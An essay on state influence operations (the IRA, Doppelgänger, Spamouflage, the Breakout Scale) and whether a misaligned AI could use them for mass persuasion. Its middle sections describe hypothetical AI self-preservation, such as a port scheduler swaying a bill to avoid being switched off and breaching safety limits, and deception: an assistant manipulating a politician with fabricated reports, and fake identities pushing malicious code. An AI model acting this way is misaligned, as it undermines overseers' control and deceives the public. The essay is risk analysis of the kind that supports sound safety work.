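# State influence operations as a channel a misaligned AI could use for mass persuasion

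## How state influence operations work

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and firms for hire run these operations, mostly through social media, messaging apps and news websites, and target both domestic and foreign audiences. Concealment distinguishes them from ordinary advocacy. An ambassador can openly attack a trade deal in a newspaper column, but publishing the same column under the name of an invented local pensioner would be part of an influence operation. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) treats the intent to deceive an audience as the mark of inauthentic activity, and notes that true facts can serve that intent too. It also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons or information and leaves the choice to them, from manipulation, which often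 plants a false belief or influences people without their noticing.

### From the client's order to the client's report

American prosecutors described one such operation in two 2018 court filings. In February, a grand jury charged the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, with conspiring to defraud the United States. In September, an FBI agent swore a complaint against the chief accountant of Project Lakhta, the larger Russian effort to which the agency belonged. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* and *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (2018) contain allegations, not a court's findings. But they quote budgets, internal messages and instructions to staff, and together they describe the operation from its funding to its results.

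An influence operation needs a client who wants an outcome and will pay for it. Suppose a government wants a neighbouring country to drop its plans for a naval harbour, which that country's parliament will vote on in spring. To hide the government's role, an official hires an influence contractor, a private firm that builds or runs influence operations for governments or other clients. The official asks the firm to turn people on the coast against the harbour. In the Russian case, prosecutors traced the money to companies controlled by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with Russian government contracts. By September 2016 the monthly budget had passed 73 million roubles, about $1.25 million, though that sum also paid for work aimed at Russians at home and at other countries. His companies booked the payments as software support and spread them over some fourteen bank accounts. Clients hire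 contractors partly for this kind of deniability, as the AI developer Anthropic observes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

Next, staff use audience data, which are records on people or groups, to decide whom to reach and with what message. For the harbour, the contractor's analysts choose fishing towns that already distrust the capital and inland taxpayers who resent big projects. The Russian staff began with cruder methods. They logged the size of American political groups online, how often members posted and how many comments each post drew, and in June 2014 two employees toured nine US states to gather impressions. A Texas activist who took the staff for fellow Americans advised them to concentrate on "purple states like Colorado, Virginia & Florida", and they adopted the phrase. In a collection of essays for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), the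 analyst João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos considers personal data more important than content, because a post that stirs one group may have no effect on another.

Writers then produce the material. One drafts a line for the coast: "My father fished this bay for forty years. After the harbour, who will?" A colleague turns the same complaint into a yearly cost per household for inland taxpayers. At the Internet Research Agency, these writers were called "specialists". They worked day and night shifts that matched American time zones and had a list of US holidays. By July 2016, more than eighty employees worked in the American section. The US Department of Justice's complaint describes a process much like that of a newspaper's editorial desk, in which staff summarised an American article, wrote down the line to take on it, noted approval and passed the task on. In 2017, staff were warned against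 using Breitbart headlines in liberal groups or *Washington Post* headlines in conservative ones.

To post the line about the father, the contractor needs a persona who can speak as his daughter. A persona is an invented identity, with a name, picture and history, through which an operator posts or writes. The contractor's persona is Marta, a 61-year-old retired schoolteacher with a long record of posts about her garden. As Marta, the contractor posts the line in her town's Facebook group, and a website that looks like a regional newspaper quotes her in an article about worried locals. Prosecutors name a real persona, "Bertha Malone", whose profile placed her in New York City. The Russian staff used her account to set up an anti-immigration Facebook page called "Stop A.I." (the initials stood for "All Invaders"), which reached almost 1.4 million people in one week of July 2017.

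Most posts by unknown schoolteachers get little attention, so other accounts have to promote Marta's. Some belong to other personas, who agree with her or ask her friendly questions. Others form a bot network, a set of accounts run by software, often to repeat and boost what other accounts post. Together they make a handful of writers look like a crowd, and they may push the post up the platform's rankings. The contractor hopes a real fisherman will share it, because others would then see the message coming from someone genuine. According to the US Department of Justice, the Russian organisation had a main account that posted and auxiliary accounts that linked to it and reposted its posts. The organisation also bought advertisements. Some real Trump supporters and grassroots groups shared its material without knowing where it came from, and its staff monitored how far the material spread.

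Finally, the contractor reports to the client, who decides whether to pay for another month. In the harbour campaign, the contractor reports 240,000 views for Marta's post and describes the mood on the coast as "shifting". Many of those views may come from the contractor's own bot network, and nobody has asked voters about the harbour. The Russian staff recorded audience size, likes, comments and reposts, and managers graded the work. In September 2016 a reviewer criticised the specialist behind one Facebook group for publishing too few attacks on Hillary Clinton. Chinese propagandists have since used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their posting for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Such reports are good evidence of what an operation did but poor evidence of what it achieved, because people whose jobs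 depend on them have a strong incentive to inflate the numbers.

### The Breakout Scale

Outside investigators have a similar problem, because they can count posts and shares but cannot readily tell whether anyone changed their mind. Ben Nimmo, who has studied influence operations since 2014 and later became an investigator at OpenAI, proposed a partial solution in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution and explained it again, with worked cases, in his chapter for Jackson and colleagues. His Breakout Scale rates how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts, using six categories modelled on those for tropical storms. The lower ratings depend on how many communities and platforms the operation reached. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readership of a local paper. Platforms include social media, newspapers and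 celebrities' public statements.

| Category | What puts an operation there | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform. | Twitter bots that repost one another while other users ignore them |
| Two | It appears on several platforms without leaving its first community, or reaches several communities on a single platform. | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that placed forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response; also a 2019 Internet Research Agency operation that reached both Black Lives Matter supporters and conservatives, but only on Instagram |
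| Three | It appears on several platforms, and several communities share it on each. | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Venezuela began to spread its content |
| Four | Mainstream media report its material uncritically. | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets, both from Internet Research Agency accounts |
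| Five | Celebrities, politicians included, amplify it. | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens to cause, a direct effect on events, law, policy or diplomacy. | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

Nimmo ranks celebrities above newspapers because a candidate who repeats a planted story gets many newsrooms to cover it at once, and a pop star spreads it to people who may never read the news. He also advises rating individual moments as well as whole operations, since a long campaign's impact varies and an investigator who dismisses it after one weak post could miss a later one that spreads widely. One Spamouflage video from November 2020 was a Category Two because only a cluster of accounts with cartoon cats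 as profile pictures reposted it. Another, on the pandemic in America, became a Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister shared it with his 1.7 million followers.

The scale rates an operation's potential, and Nimmo is explicit that it does not measure actual effect on a society. He notes that an operation has failed if nobody sees it, but that being seen does not make it a success. If a presenter on national radio reads out Marta's post as the view of people on the coast, the harbour operation moves up to Category Four, even if no listener is persuaded. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the scale as a gauge of "impact", which can blur this distinction. At its top end, the scale also has trouble with outcomes that have several causes. Nimmo puts the storming of the US Congress in January 2021 in Category Six, as the outcome of a sustained false story about electoral fraud, but American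 politicians were telling that story openly, and the rating cannot separate their part from anyone else's.

The scale can also underrate operations that work through private relationships. An operator who spends months befriending thirty people may change more votes than one whose meme reaches a million, yet still rate near the bottom. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral better than those that work through relationships, and that AI makes the second kind cheaper to run. A low rating is therefore decent evidence that a broadcast-style campaign failed, but much weaker evidence that a relationship-based one did.

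### A short history

The Internet Research Agency set the pattern for covert online propaganda. It registered as a company in July 2013 and grew to hundreds of employees, with departments for graphics, data analysis, search rankings, IT and finance. It set up its American section in the spring of 2014. Prosecutors say that by 2016 it was backing Donald Trump, but its stated goal was broader, to spread distrust of candidates and of the political system. On 12 November 2016, days after the election, it organized rallies in New York both for and against the president-elect. Other states adopted similar methods. In 2019 Twitter released data on 940 accounts that it linked to the Chinese government. Jacob Wallis and his colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that some had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment before switching abruptly to Chinese-language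 posts about the Hong Kong protests. In his chapter for Jackson and colleagues, Wallis writes that the team hypothesized that an intermediary had bought them on a market for such accounts.

*Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021) found private firms running manipulation campaigns for political clients in 48 countries in 2020, up from nine in 2017, and traced almost $60 million in contracts since 2009. The firms created fake accounts, chose audiences for targeted messages and used bots to make topics trend. Bradshaw and her colleagues suspect that the true spending was much higher, since they counted only confirmed reports. The rise in countries may be partly due to journalists looking harder, because the inventory starts from news articles.

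Governments or parties manipulate opinion online in both democracies and authoritarian states. Bradshaw and colleagues found this in 81 countries, including Russia, China and North Korea but also Sweden, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They attribute such activity to government agencies in 62 countries. In the Philippines, for example, the police used Facebook to shape the story of military action against terrorism. A country can be among the 81 because of a party's election campaign alone, so its inclusion does not prove that its government ran a covert operation. Takedown reports, in which a platform or AI developer describes an operation whose accounts it removed, show a similar range of countries. According to Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022), the company removed 52 networks from more than thirty countries in 2021, and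 most of the operations targeted people in their own country. According to USC (2021), an election-security bulletin from the University of Southern California, Facebook had earlier said that locals ran about half of the operations it had removed since 2017, in places including Britain, the United States, Brazil and India. Some Western specialists now want their own side to have more of this capacity. In *Beyond Spam Bots*, a study from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026) warn at length about AI-driven disinformation and then recommend that Western practitioners use the same tools offensively.

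Operators began using generative AI in about 2023. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covers five cases, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate, debug code, and invent names and biographies for fake accounts. All five mixed this output with traditional material such as manually written posts and copied memes, and none rose above Category Two. Operators have since used AI in more elaborate ways. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, also from OpenAI, reports that they may use different models at different stages of the work. By 2026 Anthropic was finding customers who used its model Claude to build target databases, persona systems and scoring sheets that managers used to rank their staff.

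Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe an influence operation in which AI programs do nearly all the work. One program looks for receptive communities, others invent the personas, write the material and post it, and another measures the results and revises the plan. A further program coordinates them with little human oversight, and people are needed only to decide the operation's purpose. They judge that commercially available tools are already sufficient to build such a system.

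A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Could such a system use the infrastructure that states and their contractors have built for influence operations, and would that let it persuade large numbers of people?

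## Why a misaligned AI might want this machinery

A misaligned AI could find political influence useful even if it had no political aims. Suppose the neighbouring country builds its harbour after all, and an AI system schedules the ships. Its developers wanted fast, safe unloading, but training left the system pursuing only tonnage, and it would breach safety limits to move more. Parliament is now debating a bill that would let inspectors switch such systems off. The system can't move any tonnage while it is off, so the bill's defeat would serve its aim. The contractor that invented Marta still has her account, which could give the system a way to influence the debate. Saying that the system "wants" the bill to fail means only that it picks actions that make failure more likely, not that it has feelings.

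The reasoning applies beyond ports. Almost any long-term aim is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so systems with very different aims might all seek power over people. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks this idea into six premises, which run from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to a catastrophe by 2070. He gives each a rough probability and arrives at about 5% overall, a figure he later raised. Splitting up the argument lets a reader see which premise is most doubtful, and it helps to split up the case about influence operations in the same way.

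### Five claims in a chain

State influence operations would give a misaligned AI a route to mass persuasion only if all five of these claims are true.

| Claim | What would bear it out | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Motive:** persuasion would help a misaligned AI reach its aims. | AI systems try to sway people, without an instruction to do so, when this helps them towards an aim. | Misaligned systems get what they pursue by other means, such as hacking or hiding, and leave opinion alone. |
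| **Working machinery:** the machinery exists and works. | Investigators trace networks to states or contractors, and researchers measure a change in what the audience thinks or does. | Careful studies of large operations find no change in their audiences. |
| **Access:** an AI could gain use of it. | Operators let AI agents run accounts and campaigns with little review, or agents obtain control of such accounts themselves. | People approve every important step, and agents cannot get past them. |
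| **Advantage:** it would add something the AI could not easily get otherwise. | Established personas, private audience data or a state's protection make a campaign clearly more effective or harder to stop. | New accounts or ordinary chatbots do the job as well for little money. |
| **Scale:** the result would be large enough to matter. | An operation changes a close vote, a law or an important official's decision. | Effects fade within days or disappear among competing messages. |

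The argument holds only if every claim does, so someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it were true, would give the whole argument about 33%. A more capable AI could get into a contractor's systems more easily, which strengthens Access, but it could also do without them more easily, which weakens Advantage. The argument therefore best fits an AI of middling ability, one that could run a campaign through existing accounts but would struggle to build up its own unnoticed.

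Even if one link in this argument fails, AI persuasion could still be dangerous. For example, if chatbots persuaded people better than any covert network, the Advantage link would fail, but the danger would come from the chatbots instead.

### What persuasion could gain for the system

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists social manipulation among six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, developing technology and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and encourage courses of action that suit it. A reader's 2020 summary of the book mentions persuading whole countries as one possibility.

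Bostrom counts an ability as one of these "superpowers" only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that far ahead would hardly need a contractor's fake personas, so his account supports Motive much better than Advantage. In a review of the book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that a great gain in intelligence must bring a great gain in power. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no great control over the smaller animal. If Davis is right, takeover is less likely, but ready-made means of influence are more valuable to an AI, because intelligence alone would not provide them.

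Later work focuses on the people and institutions that oversee AI. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) examines how an AI's communication could distort people's decisions about developing, containing, overseeing and governing AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) deals mainly with human misuse, but it also lists evading oversight as one way an AI that has escaped human control could use manipulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control and harmful manipulation as separate systemic risks, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes. An AI that took over an influence operation would fall under both.

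In the port example, the inspection bill is the obvious target. Personas could warn dockers about lost jobs and taxpayers about the cost, and the bill's opponents wouldn't have to know or share the system's reason for opposing it. This would be far easier than persuading people to care about tonnage, a goal with no natural supporters. Even a temporary delay would help the system, because it could keep unloading in the meantime.

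In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), AI safety researcher Beth Barnes describes a pessimistic picture of the world ten years later, in which companies facing unwelcome regulation use their companion chatbots to rouse public sympathy for an AI that is "afraid of getting modified or shut down". The companies direct the campaign in her scenario, but a misaligned AI would have the same reason to spread the message, whether or not it felt afraid.

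Persuasion could also help the system get deployed more widely. If fake accounts posing as harbour masters praised it in trade forums, more ports might install it, and shutting it down would become more disruptive as more trade came to depend on it. Persuasion might also discredit critics. If an inspector reported a safety breach, for example, dozens of fake accounts could accuse her of taking money from a rival firm. Parliament might still read her report but trust it less.

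Finally, an AI might try to divide states that could act together. For example, two countries might plan common rules for port inspections because, if only one inspected its ports, ships could move to the other. An influence network could tell each country's public that the other country intends to cheat. Existing operations would need little adjustment, since the Internet Research Agency already aimed to spread distrust.

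### Swaying a public and swaying a minister

A network could try to stop the inspection bill by shifting many voters slightly, but this would depend on members of parliament noticing. It could instead concentrate on the minister who can withdraw the bill, whose habits, worries and trusted contacts an AI could study for months. Analysts using the Breakout Scale would probably miss this second kind of operation until the minister acted.

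*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, uses a hypothetical politician to show how a misaligned AI could sway officials. The politician's AI assistant wants to get rid of a longtime adviser. The politician already trusts the assistant, having once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill and then seen the state pay $40 million for emergency repairs. The assistant now reports that the adviser is secretly disloyal. Over the following month, the chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work, an AI-fabricated think-tank report describes his poor judgement on foreign policy, and constituent emails, some of them synthetic, demand action on an issue he had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence on the other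 side, the assistant gives the weakest arguments available.

Most of this plot needs no influence network. The assistant gets its record of good advice and its control over what the politician reads through its ordinary work. A contractor could supply the emails and the think tank, which make one source look like several. The author lists eight things that shape what people believe, and personas can imitate some of them: what other people seem to think, how often a claim comes up, and what evidence appears to support it. A long record of useful help, which the author considers the AI's main advantage, is much harder to imitate.

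The scenario makes strong assumptions: its AIs outperform people at every job that can be done remotely, speed up AI research a hundredfold and try hard to deceive, and different models may collude. The author then answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI slowly. The author replies that adoption is well under way, citing US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that the AI model Grok would join Google's on the Pentagon's network. The second is that officials are too stubborn to persuade, but the author argues that they have strong reasons to believe a source that keeps helping them succeed. The third is that the truth will come out. The author's counterexample is tobacco executives, who kept insisting that smoking was safe despite others' efforts to correct them. Rival AIs might expose one another's lies, but only if they were inclined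 to and had the opportunity.

One reader of *Powerful misaligned AIs* pointed to a case in which British police banned Israeli fans from a football match and cited evidence that an AI had made up, including an earlier visit by the team that never took place. The case is evidence that officials accept false AI output. It doesn't show whether an AI could steer them on purpose, because nobody had intended to deceive the police.

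Another reader objected that politicians already depend on human experts who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and that democracies have survived these experts' influence. The author replied that an AI could filter most of what a decision-maker reads and work on many decision-makers at once, which no human adviser can do. The reader agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to very capable systems, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong name for the problem. If officials come to follow AI advice because it is usually excellent, a misaligned assistant gains little from a state influence operation's few thousand fake accounts.

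### Persuasion tools in human hands

AI persuasion could also do great harm without a power-seeking AI. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in *Persuasion Tools* (2020), an essay he wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk and labelled as speculation. He describes six types of tool, four of which closely resemble tools used in influence operations.

| Kokotajlo's tool | What it does | Nearest equivalent in an influence operation |
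|---|---|---|
| Analyzer | Tests messages and studies groups of people to shape and target content | Audience data, and comparisons of how posts perform |
| Feeder | Selects the news and search results that people see | Bot networks that try to push posts up a platform's rankings |
| Chatbot | Talks to the target directly, and its owner can retrain it to promote a view | A persona that answers replies without a human writer |
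| Coach | Reads the conversation so far and advises a person on what to say next | Software that drafts an operator's messages |
| Drug | Makes the target more suggestible | None |
| "Imperius Curse" | Makes a target accept a belief or request through an input found by trial and error; probably works on AIs and not on people | None yet, though it could matter where officials rely on AI assistants |

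Kokotajlo expects these tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, so society's reasoning gets worse, but not massively. He takes the threat seriously partly because small gains can be enough, and gives the example of an analyzer that makes ideas spread 10% better. If each person who shared a post passed it on to 1.1 others instead of one, the tenth round of sharing would be about 2.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Real posts usually die out sooner, which limits the effect.

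In his account, ideologies benefit from the tools. Their followers use them to recruit outsiders and strengthen their own faith, and the movements with the most money and data gain an advantage over the others. He expects this to leave fewer, more powerful ideologies and a society less able to notice and solve problems, including those that AI creates. He gave a 5% chance that this would prove a more important cause than AI alignment.

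The essay ends with a short story by Jack Clark in which people remain in charge. A general wants to bury criticism of a government rule, so his staff use a few thousand fake accounts to start an argument with at least three sides. The plan works. That evening his teenage daughter tells him that, after reading about the argument, she no longer trusts the way laws are made.

Barnes also treats persuasive AI as partly separate from misalignment. She was interested in the years before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods, because a system could learn to persuade someone in an hour's conversation without being able to plan that far ahead. An AI passes her strictest test for "highly competent persuasion" if a person who knows that it may lie and fake its sources has about an even chance of coming to trust it above other sources for the next few days. She gave what she called "very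 made-up" estimates of a 15% chance that such a system would be feasible at least a year before long-range planning, and a 30% chance for a companion that influences its user like a charismatic, opinionated partner.

Overall, she judged the separate persuasion problem to be perhaps ten times smaller than standard alignment failure. Dividing the risk another way, she estimated that about a quarter of scenarios resembling alignment failure involve society-wide persuasion, and nearly all involve some deception. In her view, once an AI can plan strategically, manipulation becomes one of several tools it might use to gain power. This supports Motive only modestly, because another tool may work better.

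These arguments need different evidence. If a government uses AI to flood a neighbour's social media, that is consistent with what Kokotajlo describes and may support the claim that the machinery works, but it is not evidence that any AI has aims of its own. The two dangers could still make each other worse. A public that reasons badly would be slower to spot a misaligned AI, and a propaganda department that spent years improving its tools would leave more for such an AI to use.

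### Objection: a capable AI could build its own network

An AI that can write as Marta can presumably also invent a persona like her. New accounts cost little, and the AI could fill in a history for each one. It could also buy used accounts, as the Chinese operation that Wallis's team studied seems to have done. According to *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model set up fake online identities unprompted and tried to convince real people to accept malicious code into open-source software. The incident supports Motive and counts against Advantage, because the model turned to deception on its own and did not need borrowed personas. However, persuading a few programmers is a much smaller task than swaying public opinion across a country.

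Defenders of the chain can answer that some parts of an operation take time or connections to acquire. Marta, unlike an account opened last week, has neighbours who have known her for years. A contractor may also hold private records on voters and have staff who can sign contracts, pay for advertisements and meet people in person. The state itself might be the most useful part, because investigators who discovered the port campaign would probably blame the government whose contractor ran it. That government might protect the operation or deny its existence without ever asking whether an AI had changed the instructions.

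Using a state network for protection would also expose an AI to the platforms and intelligence agencies that already hunt for such networks, and the AI would have to hide its activity from the contractor's staff as well. The case for borrowing a network is strongest when it is established and has real followers and careless managers. The case fails when the network consists of recently made accounts that mostly repost one another.

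### Objection: chatbots already reach more people

Far more people already talk to AI systems than any known covert network has engaged. Those conversations may also be more persuasive. Barnes argues that persuasion is limited by a shortage of personal time, and that friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than advertisements do because they spend so much time together. A popular assistant can give each user hours of attention. A misaligned AI inside such a product would seem to have little reason to use fake personas.

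A misaligned AI might want to use a state's covert accounts if its developer was monitoring what it told users. A company can test its own chatbot, and outsiders can ask it the same question a thousand times and compare the answers. A consistent slant, for example against port inspections, would leave evidence that anyone could reproduce. One critic of *Powerful misaligned AIs* expects developers to control what their systems tell people on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. Covert accounts avoid those controls, although they still face the platforms' controls.

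Personas can also create the appearance of independent agreement, which a chatbot cannot do alone. In the politician's story, six other sources back up the lie about the adviser, and all of them lead back to the same AI. A voter who hears from an assistant that the inspection bill is flawed might dismiss this, but then find Marta, a local news site and a retired docker all complaining about the bill. Here the network supplements the chatbot. The port scheduler does not talk to the public at all, so the reach of other companies' chatbots does not help it. The objection is therefore persuasive for an AI that already serves millions of users, but much weaker for one that does not.

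### Objection: people are hard to persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. They check messages against what they already believe and consider whether to trust the source, so most mass propaganda fails. Barnes similarly argues that people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly in the ancestral environment, so evolution should have left few simple tricks that work on everyone.

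Her evidence supports the same conclusion. Only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning from one main party to the other between 2011 and 2017. Political canvassing appears to have small effects, and when studies did detect an effect from propaganda, it was often one or two percentage points of the vote. MKUltra, the CIA's secret research into mind control, also had little success.

Barnes's main reply is that most of these attempts were brief. The studies that found effects of one or two points often involved only minutes of television a week, and nobody could afford to give every voter a patient personal correspondent. AI removes much of that cost and also makes it cheap to train a system to persuade. Barnes calculates that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations with a system in training, which could learn from how their opinions changed.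 She cautions that people may say they have changed their minds without changing what they do, and that lasting effects are much harder to measure.

Small effects can also decide close contests. Suppose the inspection bill goes to a referendum and 50.4% of voters support it. A campaign that reaches a tenth of voters and turns 2% of them from yes to no lowers support to 50.2%, and the bill still passes. If the campaign reaches a third of voters with the same effect, support falls to about 49.7% and the bill fails. The outcome depends on the campaign's reach and on how close the vote happens to be. This calculation leaves out the other side's campaign.

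None of this requires "super-persuasion", which *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) defines, in the extreme case, as the ability to reliably convince most people of any view in one conversation. The paper attributes this ability to systems significantly more advanced than those of the near future. An AI with it would overcome ordinary resistance to persuasion, but would have little use for a bot network because it could persuade people through any conversation.

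Human caution is a particular problem for covert networks used by weaker systems. Barnes's argument concerns short encounters with people the target has no reason to trust, and most of Marta's readers encounter her this way. The argument would apply less if Marta had spent two years answering her neighbours' questions about tomatoes, because they would have some reason to trust her.

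## Fake accounts and cloned news sites traced by investigators

Unlike Marta, most accounts that investigators trace to state operations are opened in bulk, used for a few days or weeks, and lost when the platform detects them.

Investigators find these accounts by looking for coincidences. Suppose an analyst suspects that the campaign against the harbour is fake but has no access to the contractor's files. She can still see when each account joined the platform, when it posts, which pictures it uses and which websites it links to, and she can look up the registration dates of those websites' addresses. If forty self-described fishermen joined on one afternoon and later post within the same second, one operator almost certainly runs them all. But she can't see who hired the operator, what the work cost or whether it changed any votes. Her method works best against careless operators. It would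 probably miss Marta, who posts alone and at hours when a retired teacher would be awake.

### Doppelgänger's three days in October

Doppelgänger is a Russian influence operation best known for copying the websites of real newspapers. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a wave of Doppelgänger activity from 7 to 9 October 2026, aimed at the American midterm elections, Israel's election later that month and France's presidential race in 2027. Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, found three layers in this activity.

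The first was a set of more than fifty fake accounts on X that the operators opened on 6 and 7 September. Most had Western women's names and posed as Israelis writing in English or as French voters. Each account posted once, and the posts came in bursts timed to the second. One supposed Israeli wrote that she kept a bag by the door, ready to flee to the airport. A supposed Frenchwoman complained that President Macron would rather pay for distant wars than help French people in difficulty. The accounts told American readers that Democrats had turned against Israel.

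The second layer was a bot network of more than 1,000 accounts, nearly all with blank profiles. Every account that Alethea sampled was created within the same eight and a half hours on 5 October. The bots spread the personas' posts by quote-posting them, embedding the originals in new posts that replied to politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. Keyword searches tend to miss posts shared this way.

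Many of the personas' posts linked to the third layer, copies of the Israeli site Walla! and the French publications *Le Parisien* and *Le Point*. One fake Walla! article claimed that nineteen Democratic senators were proposing sanctions on Israel. According to DomainTools, a company that studies internet addresses, the operation has also invented editors, analysts and reporters for such sites, with generic Western names and thin biographies that make them easy to reuse across sites.

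Alethea estimates that the bot network produced at least 150,000 quote-posts in the three days, and its figures are mostly consistent. Each account posted about once every 14 minutes, and together they managed about 80 posts a minute. That takes 80 × 14 = 1,120 accounts, which agrees with "more than 1,000". At the same pace, 150,000 posts take 1,875 minutes, or about 31 hours, which leaves plenty of time for pauses between waves. There is a minor discrepancy in Alethea's statement that the pace was enough to give a single persona's post a new boost about every five seconds, since 80 posts a minute shared equally among the 15 French posts Alethea was watching would boost each one about every eleven seconds. The total remains an estimate, perhaps based on the same posting rate, because X's suspensions had left only about 38,000 quote-posts visible by 10 October.

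This activity drew little authentic engagement. Alethea's founder, Lisa Kaplan, said that none of the posts had many views or interactions, but that their number made it likely they had reached an audience, according to InternetUA's *Росія активізує операції з впливу на американських виборців напередодні проміжних виборів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *New York Times* reporting. She may be right in a narrow sense, since ten views for each of 150,000 quote-posts would total 1.5 million, but most of those viewers would have been scrolling past a post from a stranger with no profile picture. The wave probably belongs in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, because it appeared on X and on websites without any sign that a real community took it up.

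### From matching traces to a culprit

Alethea attributes the wave to Doppelgänger with high confidence because four things matched earlier activity: the way the bot network boosted posts, the chain of intermediate pages behind the links, the choice of newspapers to copy and the bulk registration of web addresses. It also reports evidence that could point elsewhere, since commercial vendors sell parts of this method and most of the boosting accounts had Turkish location labels. But operators can disguise their location, and Alethea considers a Turkish sponsor highly unlikely because the fake articles attack Turkey.

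These matches show that the same operator had returned or that someone else was using its tools. The evidence linking the operator to the Kremlin comes from American legal filings and leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, the Russian firm that runs Doppelgänger with a partner company. All four matches would still appear if an AI agent had taken over the firm's servers and begun publishing its own stories.

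Many attributions are weaker than this one. *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examined about 9,000 posts on the social network Bluesky in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran. It selected 19 accounts because their habits and themes resembled those of known Iranian operations, and it states that this does not prove a link to Iran. Posts stressing divisions in the West were reposted most, an average of 150 times each. But only about 58% of the posts came from the 19 accounts. The rest were other people's posts that these accounts had shared, so ordinary users may have written some of the popular ones. Polls showed that 61% of Americans opposed the war, so many real people were making the same arguments.

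### What sanctions and seizures left standing

The United States and the European Union had sanctioned the firms behind Doppelgänger, and American authorities had seized many of its web addresses in September 2024. On 12 May 2025, the operators registered two new French addresses seven seconds apart and the Israeli one ninety minutes later. They left the sites unused for 17 months, until October 2026.

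Exposure seems to have changed the operators' behaviour without stopping them. Alethea was already monitoring a group of Russian-run accounts when the US Department of Justice published an affidavit about Doppelgänger on 4 September 2024. Some of the accounts then began posting fake statements attributed to well-known disinformation investigators, including Eliot Higgins, founder of the research group Bellingcat. Alethea treats the timing as a sign of a possible reaction to the affidavit, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

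Some parts of the operation last much longer than others. Its accounts on X survived for days. Other Russian networks have had similar losses. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found about 300 accounts from an operation called Matryoshka in the second quarter of 2025. Odessa Journal's *Russian influence operation “Matryoshka” is losing impact on social media* reports that X had removed 73% of the posts the researchers detected, while TikTok and Bluesky had removed more than 90%. Websites last longer, especially while nobody links to them. The staff, budget and working method have outlasted every seizure so far.

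An AI that took over only the accounts would gain little, since X might delete them within a week. It would gain much more by controlling the budget and deciding what to publish.

### Many accounts or a few trusted ones

China's Spamouflage operation has relied on volume for years. In August 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts that it tied to the operation, and linked them to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Meta also found related activity on more than fifty platforms and forums. Part of the evidence was that the accounts posted in bursts during the morning and afternoon, Beijing time, and paused for lunch and supper. About 560,000 accounts followed the pages, but Meta concluded that the operators had probably bought many of the pages from spammers, with fake followers already attached.

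Later discoveries have been larger and harder to interpret. In August 2026 X reported a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that some 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate American debate about AI and energy, including messages against data centres. X did not explain what the other 99.9% were doing, according to *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026), and it is unclear whether they belong to Spamouflage. Some may have been held for later use. In 2020 Twitter, as X was then called, had disclosed a Chinese network that used about 150,000 accounts to boost 23,750 core ones.

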